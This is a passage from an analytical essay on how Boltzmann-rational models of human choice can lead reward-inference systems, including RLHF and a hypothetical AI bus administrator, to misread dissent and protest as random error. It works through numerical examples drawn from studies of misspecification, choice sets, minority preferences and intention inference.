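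In one of their examples, a person on a grid can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, but sees only four steps ahead and so takes the small one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to the person as the larger one, or more, and becomes more confident each time the person repeats the choice. Similarly, a worker who thinks only about this week's wages may accept a shift pattern that will ruin their health, and a Boltzmann observer would take each day without complaint as evidence that they do not mind it.

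More surprisingly, a robot often learned more about rewards from biased behaviour, when it modelled the bias correctly, than from perfectly rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, a car planning seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching it. A car planning three steps ahead left the road to overtake, but only if its reward function put enough weight on speed, so the robot could tell some of the reward functions apart.

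Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann noise can have the same benefit. A worker who never errs will protest at a cost of 4 whether the grievance is 6 or 12, so the observer cannot tell which it is. A Boltzmann worker protests less often when the grievance is smaller, so over many days the observer can infer the strength of the grievance from the frequency of protest. This benefit depends on the observer having the right model of the noise.

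In many of the simulations, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even a robot that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than the Boltzmann one. So an observer who suspects that workers comply out of fear could gain from adding fear to the model, even without knowing its exact strength.

Later work makes the 2021 result look less severe. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which is high for people with strong biases. In 2023, Ghosal and colleagues found that adjusting β removes part of the damage. In their simulation of people who were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the best moment of an experience, the robot's regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with β estimated, and 0.05 with the biases known. Estimating β did not help when the simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic.

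Fitting β can account for some systematic errors as extra noise, but it does not identify their cause. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model reproduced the behaviour well, but about equally well with every reward function the researchers tried, so better fitting could not identify the right one.

### Whether a small modelling error stays small

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, averaged over what the person actually does, and it is zero when the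 model is exactly right.

The discouraging theorem covers choices along a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. It shows that for any model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, there could be a person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than the tolerance, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions would also be the ones this person was most likely to take.

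The proof works by changing the person's behaviour only at the observed actions. In the researchers' example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees one choice. People with one unusual set of values are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, their overall behaviour still matches the model's predictions almost exactly. But the observed choice falls inside the interval, so an observer who relies on the model misinterprets it.

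Hong and colleagues consider this contrived and unlikely in practice, since the error has to fall exactly on the data. That seems right for steering, but a milder form of the same problem arises with dissent, because a model can be accurate about nearly everything workers do and still be wrong about the one act that matters.

Suppose contented workers protest on 1% of days at a cost of 8, while a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts 0.03%. The divergence is only 0.024, about the same as believing that a fair coin lands heads 61% of the time. Yet if the model is right about aggrieved workers, the true likelihood ratio for a protest is 12 instead of 355. After seeing a protest, an observer who started with a 1% belief in a grievance should raise it to 11%, but the model gives 78%. The error exaggerates the evidence for a grievance. If contented workers protested less often than the model predicts,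 the model would understate that evidence, and the divergence would be even smaller.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as its reward rises and then more likely again. If k is the minimum curvature, then

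average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × divergence

The divergence is an average over the situations the person actually meets. Halving it therefore halves the upper limit on the error, so work on better models should eventually reduce the error.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on k. For the worker's protest at a cost of 4 and β = 1, suppose the grievance lies between 0 and 12. At the top of that range, workers protest almost every day, so the curve is nearly flat and k is only about 0.0003. The theorem then limits the squared error to about 6,000 times the divergence. The squared error cannot exceed 144 in any case, so the theorem adds information only if the divergence is below 0.024. A valid linear bound can therefore be of little use in estimating how strongly a person objects.

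Simulations gave better results than the theorem guarantees. The researchers simulated people who underestimated chance or the future in three gridworlds, and people who misjudged the power of their engines in a game called Lunar Lander. In each case, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected landings from 10 volunteers, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the volunteers, then mixed its behaviour in increasing proportions into a model of a near-perfect player. As the model came closer to the volunteers' behaviour, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved.

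These experiments had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and people revealed it with every move. They are good evidence that a small error does not always ruin reward inference, but they did not test inference from a single rare act.

### Mistakes that unlimited data would correct

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an observer would infer from unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if an observer who uses it still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Under their stricter definition, two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

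They prove that this happens only when the two functions differ in certain harmless ways. We can multiply every reward by the same positive number, add bonuses that cancel over a whole course of action, or move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same. They then show that a model which would be reliable if correct tolerates exactly those errors that have the same effect on behaviour as one of these changes.

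A wrong β passes this test because the observer can cancel the error by rescaling every reward, as Milli and colleagues found for maximum likelihood estimates. The inferred ranking of policies therefore stays correct.

Other errors fail the test. Suppose a protest costs the worker 4 now and would bring better shifts next year, worth 12. The worker gives next year only a quarter of its proper weight, so a protest feels worth 0.25 × 12 − 4 = −1. At β = 1, the worker protests on 27% of days. An observer who assumes that the worker gives next year 90% of its weight infers that the better shifts are worth 3.3, less than the protest costs. The observer therefore ranks compliance higher, although at a 90% weight a protest is worth 0.9 × 12 − 4 = 6.8 to the worker.

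Changing β cannot fix this. With unlimited data, the observer infers utilities such that β times the difference in utility between two options equals the logarithm of the ratio of how often the person chooses each. For any positive β, the option chosen more often gets the higher utility, so the inferred ranking is right only if people choose the better option more often. With random error, however large, they still do so as long as β is above zero. Fear, habit or short-sightedness may lead them to choose the worse option more often, and more data would not then correct the ranking.

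Skalse and Abate's result seems to conflict with the experiments in which a wrong β did damage, partly because those experiments used little data. Suppose a worker with β = 1 is aggrieved, protesting has a cost of 4, and an observer starts with a 1% prior that the worker is aggrieved. Overcoming that prior takes about two days of observation, on average, if the observer assumes the right β, and about nineteen if the observer assumes β = 0.1. Observers with these two assumptions disagree after a single protest but agree after a year.

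The other reason is that the theorem assumes the observer can rescale every reward. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their candidate functions the same overall size, and in the table above the grievance can only be 0 or 6. An observer who cannot rescale the rewards to compensate for a wrong β may remain wrong forever. The same is true whenever something outside the model, such as a known wage, fixes the scale.

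The protection also requires a single β. Suppose a worker likes early shifts better than night shifts by 1 and late shifts better than night shifts by 2, and chooses with β = 1 throughout. If the observer assumes β = 0.1 for choices between early and night shifts but the correct β for choices between late and night shifts, then with unlimited data the observer will conclude that early shifts are better than night shifts by 10, and will wrongly rank early shifts above late ones. Assuming too low a β makes the observer discount a choice when there are few data, but exaggerate the preference when there are many, because only a very strong preference could produce the observed choice frequencies at that β.

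This matters for the method Horter and colleagues published in 2026, which lowers β for individual comparisons that a second language model classifies as biased. The method uses β to correct the form of the error, which can work when the second model identifies the bias correctly. The second model, rather than the people who made the comparisons, determines which judgements count as biased, and its developers decide how it looks for bias. If it misclassifies an unusual value as a bias, the system gives less weight to the people who hold that value, and Skalse and Abate's result for a wrong β does not protect against this.

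### Listing options the person did not have

An observer can have the right β and the right form of error and still misread a choice by comparing it with the wrong alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this problem in 2021. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this work shows a wrong choice set can be catastrophic in some cases.

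The worker's protest shows how bad it can be. Suppose the company handbook describes a private complaints procedure that would settle any grievance at a cost of only 1. In reality nobody reads the complaints, and the workers know it, so they can only comply or protest, and protesting costs 6. For a worker with a grievance of 6, protesting is exactly as good as complying, so at β = 1 the worker protests on about half of days.

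| What the observer sees | Correct choice set | Choice set with the imaginary procedure |
|---|---|---|
| One protest | 202 to 1 for a grievance | 3.7 to 1 for a grievance |
| One day of compliance | 2 to 1 against | 110 to 1 against |
| One of each | 101 to 1 for | 30 to 1 against |

An observer who believes the handbook expects an aggrieved worker to complain on almost 99% of days, so it treats every day without a complaint as strong evidence that the worker has no grievance. Even a protest is only weak evidence of a grievance, because the observer thinks an aggrieved worker would have chosen the easier option of complaining. The longer the observer watches a worker who is in fact aggrieved, the more certain it becomes that the worker is contented.

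An extra option does this much damage because it would have been the best one under the hypothesis the observer is testing. The observer therefore sees whatever the worker does instead as a decision against that option. An imaginary option that is equally unattractive under both hypotheses has almost no effect, since the observer never expected anyone to take it.

Leaving out a real option causes a different error. Suppose the complaints procedure works, but the observer doesn't know about it and sees only whether people turn up for their shifts. A worker who makes a complaint and then goes to work appears to have complied. The observer treats that day as 2 to 1 evidence against a grievance, but with the correct choice set it would be 3.7 to 1 evidence in favour.

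More observations of the same kind will not correct either mistake. The observer has to find out what the worker could do and what the worker believed would happen if they did it, or else offer the options directly. In an anonymous ballot between the old shifts and the new ones, for example, the observer knows the choice set because the observer wrote it.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that when people were equally unreliable in both tasks (the same low β), the robot learned more from a choice between two routes than from a demonstration, even though a demonstration selects from far more possibilities. An unreliable person with many options will often pick one that reveals little about what they value, whereas either choice from a well-chosen pair is informative. This works only if the options differ in something people care about. If a ballot compares two shift patterns but the workers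 object to how the company treated a colleague, their votes will clearly show which pattern they prefer without revealing that objection.

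## Telling a minority's preference from random error

An observer who watches a whole workforce can count how many people protest. The simplest way to interpret the count is to fit one reward function to everyone, but an observer who does this can mistake a minority's real grievances for random error.

Suppose a company has 10,000 workers, protesting lowers a worker's utility by 4, and β is 1. A contented worker protests with probability 0.018, so if nobody has a grievance, the model predicts 180 protesters a day. Now suppose 180 workers protest, and an observer fits a single grievance v, shared by all 10,000, to that count. The best fit satisfies v − 4 = ln(0.018/0.982) ≈ −4, so v is approximately 0. The observer concludes that nobody has a grievance and that all 180 protested by mistake.

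A rival explanation is that 200 workers, or 2%, have a grievance of 6 and the other 9,800 would never protest. Each aggrieved worker protests with probability 0.881, which predicts 176 protesters. On this account, none of the protesters made a mistake, but the 24 or so aggrieved workers who stayed at their posts did.

One day's count cannot distinguish these explanations. If everybody is contented, the daily total varies randomly by about 13 in either direction, so 176 and 180 are equally unremarkable. Under the minority explanation, it varies by only about 5, and in principle a few weeks of totals would reveal the difference. In practice, bad weather or a rumour could easily move the total by more than 13. The observer needs to know who protested, or how the protesters behave when something changes.

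### Whether the same people come back

If protests are random errors, Monday's protesters are no more likely than other workers to protest on Tuesday, so about 3 of the 10,000 workers would protest on both days. If there is an aggrieved minority, about 155 would protest on both days.

The comparison works for any mixture of workers. Let p be a worker's own daily probability of protesting. If each day's choice is independent, the share of Monday's protesters who return on Tuesday is

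return rate = average of p² / average of p = average of p + (variance of p / average of p)

When every worker has the same p, the variance is zero and the return rate equals the ordinary rate of protest, 1.8%. Any excess over that rate measures how much workers differ. With the aggrieved minority, the return rate is 88%.

Workers could also differ in reliability. Suppose 450 contented workers have β = 0.1 and all the others choose reliably enough never to protest by mistake. Of the 450 noisy workers, 181 protest each day and 72 protest on both days, far more than the 3 expected if all workers had the same error rate. So a high return rate shows that some workers are more prone to protest than others, but those workers could be either aggrieved or noisy.

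In the two-option model, a contented worker protests at most half the time at any positive cost, whatever their β. The return rate among contented workers therefore cannot exceed 50%, even if their values of β differ. A return rate of 88% means that some workers prefer to protest, and the observer can conclude this without estimating anyone's β. A low return rate does not show that workers are contented, because aggrieved workers who can manage only one day of protest will not come back.

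### Mistakes that persist

The limit of 50% assumes that a contented worker makes a fresh decision every day. People who make a mistake once often repeat it, and Laidlaw and Dragan's model allows for this because a person in it chooses a whole policy. Their Boltzmann policy distribution gives each policy π a probability:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of π) × starting weight of π

The starting weights express an assumption about how consistent people are, before rewards are factored in. Laidlaw and Dragan set them with a parameter α. A low α favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation, while a high α favours policies that vary their actions. They used α = 0.2, which predicted human players better than α = 1.

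In one example, a person walks to work by a slower route on four mornings. Afterwards, the ordinary Boltzmann model still gives the fastest route a probability of 72%, while the policy distribution gives the slower one 73%.

We can apply the model to a contented worker, again with a cost of 4, β = 1 and α = 0.2, and score each policy by its expected reward over one day. The probability of a protest is 8% on the first day, 48% after one protest and 72% after two. The calculation includes no grievance, so the probability can exceed the 50% limit even for a contented worker with a fixed bad habit.

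In Laidlaw and Dragan's tests on *Overcooked*, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although it learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners on each model of human play. When paired with a simulated human, partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the ordinary model.

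Part of the gain in prediction came from moments when players stood still. They did so most of the time, so a model could score well by usually predicting that they would do nothing. When the researchers removed those moments, the ordinary model improved, though the policy distribution still beat it. The change also showed that a version with no information about rewards, which had looked almost as good as the full one, predicted real moves badly. The same problem arises with dissent. On a day with 180 protesters, a model that predicts that every worker will comply is right about 98.2% of workers, even though it misses every protester.

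The improvement in prediction also doesn't settle what the person prefers. The model already had the reward function, so it had to treat the detour as a consistent mistake. An observer without the reward function could explain the same four mornings by supposing that the person enjoys the longer walk. We could test these explanations by showing the person a map. If they had never noticed the faster route, they would probably switch to it, and if they liked the view, they would keep taking the detour.

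### How the numbers change with the cost

Counting protesters at two different costs of protesting can distinguish some explanations that a count at one cost cannot. Raising the cost from 4 to 5 reduces the expected number of protesters from 180 to 67 if everybody is contented, but only from 176 to 146 if there is an aggrieved minority. The higher cost makes contented workers much less likely to protest by mistake, but protesting is still worth 1 more than complying to an aggrieved worker.

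The table includes two more explanations. Accidents, such as cancelled trains, could keep 1.8% of workers at home whatever a protest costs, and the observer could be counting everyone who is absent as a protester. Or workers could have fixed tastes that vary widely, as in McFadden's reading of the formula, so that each protests whenever the cost is below a personal threshold and never makes a mistake.

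| Explanation | Cost 4 | Both of two days at cost 4 | Cost 2 | Cost 5 | Cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contented, β = 1 | 180 | 3 | 1,192 | 67 | 3 |
| Accidental absence | 180 | 3 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 200 workers with a grievance of 6, β = 1 | 176 | 155 | 196 | 146 | 24 |
| 450 contented workers with β = 0.1 | 181 | 72 | 203 | 170 | 140 |
| Fixed spread of tastes, no errors | 180 | 180 | 1,192 | 67 | 3 |

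A small increase in cost would not separate the aggrieved minority from the noisy group, and might mislead the observer. At a cost of 5, the noisy group shrinks less than the aggrieved one, so an observer who treats persistence despite a higher cost as a sign of conviction would judge the noisy workers more convinced. The difference is clear at a cost of 8, when most aggrieved workers give up and most noisy ones do not.

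The first and last rows are identical at every cost, so an observer who has only totals cannot tell whether the protests are all errors or all deliberate choices, however often the cost changes. An observer who also knows who protested at each cost can tell. If tastes are fixed, the 67 people who protest at a cost of 5 were all among the 180 who protested at a cost of 4. If the protests are random errors, only about one of the 67 was.

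An employer who tests workers' sincerity by raising the penalty for protesting is punishing dissent, and the penalty may itself become a grievance. Lowering the cost is kinder and better separates the two original explanations. At a cost of 2, the model predicts 1,192 protesters if everybody is contented and 196 if there is a minority of 200. But a large increase could also come from people with mild grievances who were deterred by the original cost.

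### Whether people act together

If each worker errs independently, errors should be scattered across the company. Suppose the 10,000 workers are divided equally among 100 departments. If the protests are random errors, each department will have about 1.8 protesters on average, and the chance that any department has ten or more is about 1 in 700. If instead the 200 aggrieved workers make up two departments whose shifts changed, about 88 people will protest in each of those departments and nobody will protest elsewhere.

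Protesters' demands can also help distinguish preference from random error. If people were protesting by mistake and chose at random among twenty possible demands, two of them would make the same one only 5% of the time. Agreement on one demand is therefore hard to explain by random error, as are preparations such as setting a date in advance.

But clustering shows only that the protests have a common cause. A false rumour about pay could lead a whole department to protest, and those workers might regret it when they learned the truth. Workers may also copy one another. If 180 protesters arrive in nine coaches of twenty, and each group decided together, the observer has closer to nine independent pieces of evidence than 180. Multiplying 180 separate likelihood ratios would then greatly exaggerate the case for a grievance. Ignoring the protesters altogether because they coordinated would also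 be a mistake, since the observer would still have to explain why so many people went along.

### Asking people whether they stand by a choice

The observer can also ask the protesters whether they meant it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, developed a careful way to ask such questions about gambles. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding the rule and what the choice implies.

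The researchers recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw rules for choosing between lotteries and decided whether to let each rule choose for them. Six were standard axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, which requires somebody who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. The researchers also included the opposite of each axiom, to check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

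Participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, picked because people tend to break the axioms on them. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave the conflict as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their payment, and the wording did not favour any answer.

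The researchers repeated part of the study online with 500 people. They used only the independence axiom, which holds that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer the option containing A when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Left the conflict alone | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
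| Six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the laboratory, participants revised nearly half of the choices that broke an axiom, so many of these choices were mistakes by their own standards. In 13% of cases they dropped the axiom instead, which suggests that some apparent errors were deliberate. The 37% of conflicts they left unresolved are harder to interpret, though Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that fatigue was partly to blame. In a version where rejecting an axiom cost a dollar, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

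The online results are a reason for caution about this method. People who had accepted the opposite of the independence axiom changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had accepted the axiom itself. Some of them may have been agreeing with whatever was on the screen. An observer who asks protesters to reconsider should therefore include a control question, for example about an ordinary choice they plainly made on purpose, to see how many disown that too.

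To estimate roughly how informative such answers are, suppose that 37% of people who protested by mistake would stand by it, and that 20% of people who meant it would take it back. These rates come from the laboratory table and may be very different for protests. If all 180 protests were errors, about 67 protesters would stand by them, compared with about 144 if all were deliberate. One person's answer is fairly weak evidence, since standing by the protest favours a real preference by only 2.2 to 1, but 180 answers, if independent, would leave little doubt.

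The method also needs something for the choice to conflict with, and a protest does not break any axiom. But if a worker said in a confidential survey that the new shifts suited them and then protested against those shifts, the observer can point out the conflict and ask which response they want to keep. The observer should treat the two equally, just as Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise either the rule or the choice. It would also be fair to ask people who complied, because the minority explanation predicts that about 24 of them wish they had protested.

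Answers also depend on who is asking. If a manager asks workers whether they regret protesting, those who say no may lose their jobs. The workers' answers would then also be choices made under pressure, and hard to interpret for the same reason as the protest itself.

### The opposite mistake

An observer determined not to dismiss dissent may instead mistake accidents for intent. Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied this risk in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers added a probability ε that a player's intended move would turn into its opposite, so a player who sees a defection has to decide whether it was intended.

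The study compared two kinds of artificial player. One treated the observed moves as the true state of the game, so it could not represent an accidental defection. The other treated the opponent's intention as hidden and the move as a noisy sign of it. Both players also learned how their opponents tended to respond.

For a single move, the second player's rule follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose it expects the opponent to intend cooperation with probability p. A defection is more likely to be accidental than deliberate only if

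p × ε > (1 − p) × (1 − ε), which simplifies to 1 − p < ε

So the player forgives a defection when it thinks hostile intentions are rarer than accidents. With ε = 5% and p = 95.4%, the probability that a defection was accidental is 52%. With ε = 15% and p = 76.1%, it is only 36%. Accidents are three times as common in the second case, but the player expects much more hostility.

The player that inferred intentions cooperated more and scored higher than its rival against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last observed move. This advantage lasted until noise reached 25%, where the two players did about equally well. Against a copy of itself, the player that inferred intentions did better than the rival at 5% noise and about as well at 10%. At 15%, mutual cooperation fell to a quarter of rounds, and its score dropped below the rival's.

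The players were still good at telling accidents from hostility when this happened. They looked at five rounds at a time and forgave up to two defections at all three noise levels. A cooperative opponent stayed within that limit at least 97% of the time, and a hostile one less than 3% of the time. But opponents really were hostile more often at higher noise levels. By round 500, the learned probability that an opponent would intend to cooperate for five rounds in a row was 79% at 5% noise and 26% at 15% noise. Accidental defections had led to deliberate retaliation, which each player correctly recognised as hostile and answered with more retaliation.

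Suppose cancelled trains keep 180 workers at home and their manager disciplines them all for protesting. If the discipline gives each of them a grievance of 6, about 159 will protest the next day at a cost of 4. That is 88% of them, the rate the manager would expect if they had been aggrieved from the start, but the discipline caused their grievance. Persistence is therefore better evidence about the first day's absences if the observer measures it before anyone responds to them.

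Mahadew and Shock gave the intention-inferring player the true value of ε, which its rival did not have, so the comparison somewhat favours the intention-inferring player. A real observer would have to estimate ε and would face the same difficulties as in estimating β. The study also involved no human players. It supports the limited conclusion that reading others' intentions accurately does not prevent a conflict that began by accident.

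### When many people's choices train one reward function

Developers of language models often pool many people's judgements and fit a single reward function to them, which raises the same problem as the 10,000 workers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as who is judging or what they want. They showed that when people compare every pair of options equally often, fitting a single score ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each would win against the others, averaged over everybody.

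Such a ranking can give too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose the company holds a vote between the old and new shifts, and everybody votes by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The new shifts are better by 0.1 for 98% of workers and worse by 6 for the other 2%. The new shifts win with 51.5% of the vote, and the fitted reward function scores them 0.06 higher. But workers would be slightly better off on average with the old shifts, because the minority's loss averages 0.12 across the workforce and the majority's gain only 0.098.

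Now suppose the new shifts are worse by 60 for the minority. The vote hardly changes, because these workers were already almost certain to vote for the old shifts. But if we count each worker's less preferred option as zero, the old shifts are now worth about twelve times as much as the new ones on average. This assumes we can compare one person's utility with another's, which we cannot establish from choices alone.

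In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured this kind of loss with distortion, a ratio from voting theory. It compares the best average utility any policy could achieve with the average utility, in the worst case, of the policy a training method produces. They found that the usual ways of training language models on comparisons can have much higher distortion than a method that looks for a policy no rival would beat in a vote. Even that method cannot avoid distortion completely, because votes contain so little information about how much people have at stake.

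As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each option instead of one score. A wide range indicates that people may disagree about an option for reasons the data do not contain. This can help when people have compared many options. But with only two options and one vote each, a difference of opinion and random error can produce exactly the same totals, as they did with the 180 protesters. Developers can check whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority only if they keep several judgements from each person, linked by a name or a code.

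Methods that vary β between judgements, such as the one by Horter and colleagues, need particular care when people's preferences differ. If such a method estimated reliability from how far an answer departs from the majority's, it would give the lowest weight to the most consistent members of a minority. Contradictions between a person's own answers are safer evidence of unreliability.

### Setting β from an assumed error rate

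Pitis notes that no set of axioms determines β. A designer may measure it, or may choose a plausible rate of human error and calculate the β that would produce it.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggest such a calculation as a possible extension of their model. They propose an artificial agent that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have, without guessing what they are. To estimate what people can achieve, the agent needs to know how well they choose. If people err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, β should lie between −ln 0.05 and −ln 0.001, or roughly 3 to 7.

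The scale of the utilities makes this calculation possible. In their model, the value of an action is the probability that it achieves the goal, so the best possible action is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. At β = 3, a person choosing between these two extremes errs 4.7% of the time. The error rate rises to 31% if the person must find the one good action among ten, and it also rises when less is at stake. If we put a worker's whole life on this scale and protesting lowers the worker's utility by a tenth of the scale, a contented worker would protest on 43% of days at β = 3 and 33% at β = 7. A β based on rare errors in important choices can therefore imply very frequent errors in less important ones, and an observer who used it would dismiss as errors most protests that involve only a small loss to the worker.

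Heitzig and Potham do not use β to infer what people want, so their agent would not misread a protest in this way. The risk arises if someone uses the assumed error rate in a system that does infer preferences. In a workforce of 10,000, error rates of 0.1% to 5% mean that between 10 and 500 people choose wrongly in a yes-or-no decision. If 200 people dissent, an observer who accepts any error rate in this range can choose 2% and attribute all the dissent to error. Any minority that makes up between 0.1% and 5% of the population can be mistaken for error in the same way.

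The result is less extreme if the observer already considers a minority possible. Suppose 2% of workers object to the new shifts and both groups vote wrongly at the same rate. If that rate is 5%, a vote against the shifts has a 28% chance of coming from an objector. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 95%. The chance is exactly 50% when the error rate equals the size of the minority, so the observer will think a vote against the shifts probably came from an objector only if the minority is larger than the assumed error rate. Mahadew and Shock's rule for forgiving a single defection has the same break-even point.

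Repeated choices greatly reduce this dependence. Even at an error rate of 5%, we would expect only 25 of 10,000 contented people to vote against the new shifts twice by mistake, and fewer than one to do so four times in a row. Ten people, a minority of 0.1%, would therefore stand out if they all voted against the shifts four times. Heitzig and Potham's agent also uses repetition. In a simple version of their model where a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the agent asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. It would then obey a wrong order only if the person made the same mistake three times, which has a probability of one in a thousand.

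*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a very similar model of human choice, which also mixes Boltzmann choice with habits that reflect social norms. If a worker complies out of habit on 20% of days and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann rule, a protest at a cost of 4 still counts 49 to 1 in favour of a grievance. A day of compliance counts only 3.3 to 1 against it, compared with 8.2 to 1 without the habit. Habit, like a default of compliance, weakens only the evidence from compliance.

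An observer can also measure the error rate without first deciding who is in the minority. Suppose workers vote on the same question twice, using codes that link their ballots, and everyone votes against their own preference with probability e. Whatever a worker prefers, the probability that their two votes differ is 2e(1 − e). If 198 of 10,000 workers change their vote, e is about 1%. If 296 people vote against the new shifts in each ballot, the share who really object to them is

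(0.0296 − 0.01) / (1 − 2 × 0.01) = 0.02

or 200 workers. This calculation assumes that both groups err equally often, that nobody changes their mind and that a mistake in the first ballot does not make a mistake in the second more likely. Somebody who misunderstands the ballot paper in the same way both times will still count as having a preference, so it is worth asking a few of the 200 what they thought they were voting for.

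## Protest and civil disobedience read as costly choices

Governments have to decide how much weight to give to people who break a rule or take to the streets, and officials may one day hand some of these decisions to AI systems. Suppose a city puts such a system in charge of its buses. To save money, this administrator ends free travel for disabled residents, and some residents who are not disabled protest. Each protest costs the protester 4 units of utility in fines and lost wages. The administrator could dismiss the protests on four premises:

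1. It infers what residents want from what they do.
2. It assumes that residents choose by the Boltzmann rule, so that any act may be a mistake.
3. The reward functions it considers consist mainly of material welfare, under which a protest costs a lot and gains the protester little.
4. It sets β low, or estimates β from the same behaviour.

A resident who isn't disabled might gain about 1 unit if free travel came back, since they may need it one day. The administrator gives a prior of 1% to the hypothesis that a resident has this small interest (v = 1) and compares it with the hypothesis that the resident has no interest (v = 0). At β = 0.1, the probability of protest is 0.426 under the first hypothesis and 0.401 under the second, so one protest barely changes the administrator's belief.

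| What the administrator assumes | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the resident objects, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1, β = 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.06% |
| Gain of 1, β equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 | 1.13 | 1.13% |
| Gain of 1, β = 1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| Gain of 6, β = 0.1 | 1.37 | 1.4% |
| Gain of 6, β = 1 | 49 | 33% |

A protest becomes strong evidence only when the administrator corrects both assumptions. If it raises β to 1 but still considers only small material gains, the ratio cannot exceed exp(βv), or 2.7, whatever the resident sacrifices. If it adds a concern for disabled neighbours worth 6 but keeps β at 0.1, the ratio is only 1.37.

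This case is hypothetical, and nobody is known to have built an administrator that reasons this way. Metaviews raises a general version of the worry in its commentary *Nobody voted for this* (2025), which claims that AI turns political disagreement into "technical noise". Vincent Conitzer and colleagues come closer to the four-premise argument in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They ask whether developers should correct human feedback for psychological effects, whether the correction might remove valuable information, and whether somebody could abuse it to remove "inconvenient feedback", but they leave these questions open. Lowering β for protests would be one such correction.

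### Votes, words and the right to decide

An administrator doesn't have to learn from behaviour alone. *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* describes government as a function that turns votes, metrics, logs and model outputs into laws, budgets and enforcement. Residents can also explain themselves. If a protester writes that a neighbour can no longer get to hospital, the administrator can add concern for neighbours to its list of hypotheses, which it might not learn to do from years of watching protests.

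Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to use such explanations in training language models. One model would convert a person's comments on several possible answers, together with some facts about the person, into numerical ratings. A voting rule would then combine the ratings of many people. The result would depend heavily on the conversion, since a person who objects to every answer, or to the question itself, is hard to place on a scale.

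Words and ratings also take little effort, so people can easily exaggerate. In an example from the same paper, one evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, this evaluator pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. Using the median removes this incentive to exaggerate, because the median is 6 either way, but it also leaves the administrator unable to tell mild dislike from strong. Exaggerating by protest takes more effort, which is one reason to look at costly acts as well as ballots and letters.

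Iason Gabriel notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that relying on behaviour also makes it hard to model what people prefer in rare situations, such as emergencies, though these may matter a great deal morally. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Disabled residents who have given up going out will show little demand for buses, and an administrator that tracks only journeys will conclude that they don't need them.

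Even a perfect estimate of the protesters' preferences might not settle what the administrator should do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the human judgements used to train language models: they may extend the designers' own judgements, provide independent evidence about some fact, or carry authority. The distinction applies to citizens too. If a referendum binds the city, the administrator must carry out the result rather than estimate the voters' β. A protest doesn't usually bind anyone, but protesters often demand a say in the decision, which a more accurate estimate of their preferences doesn't give them.

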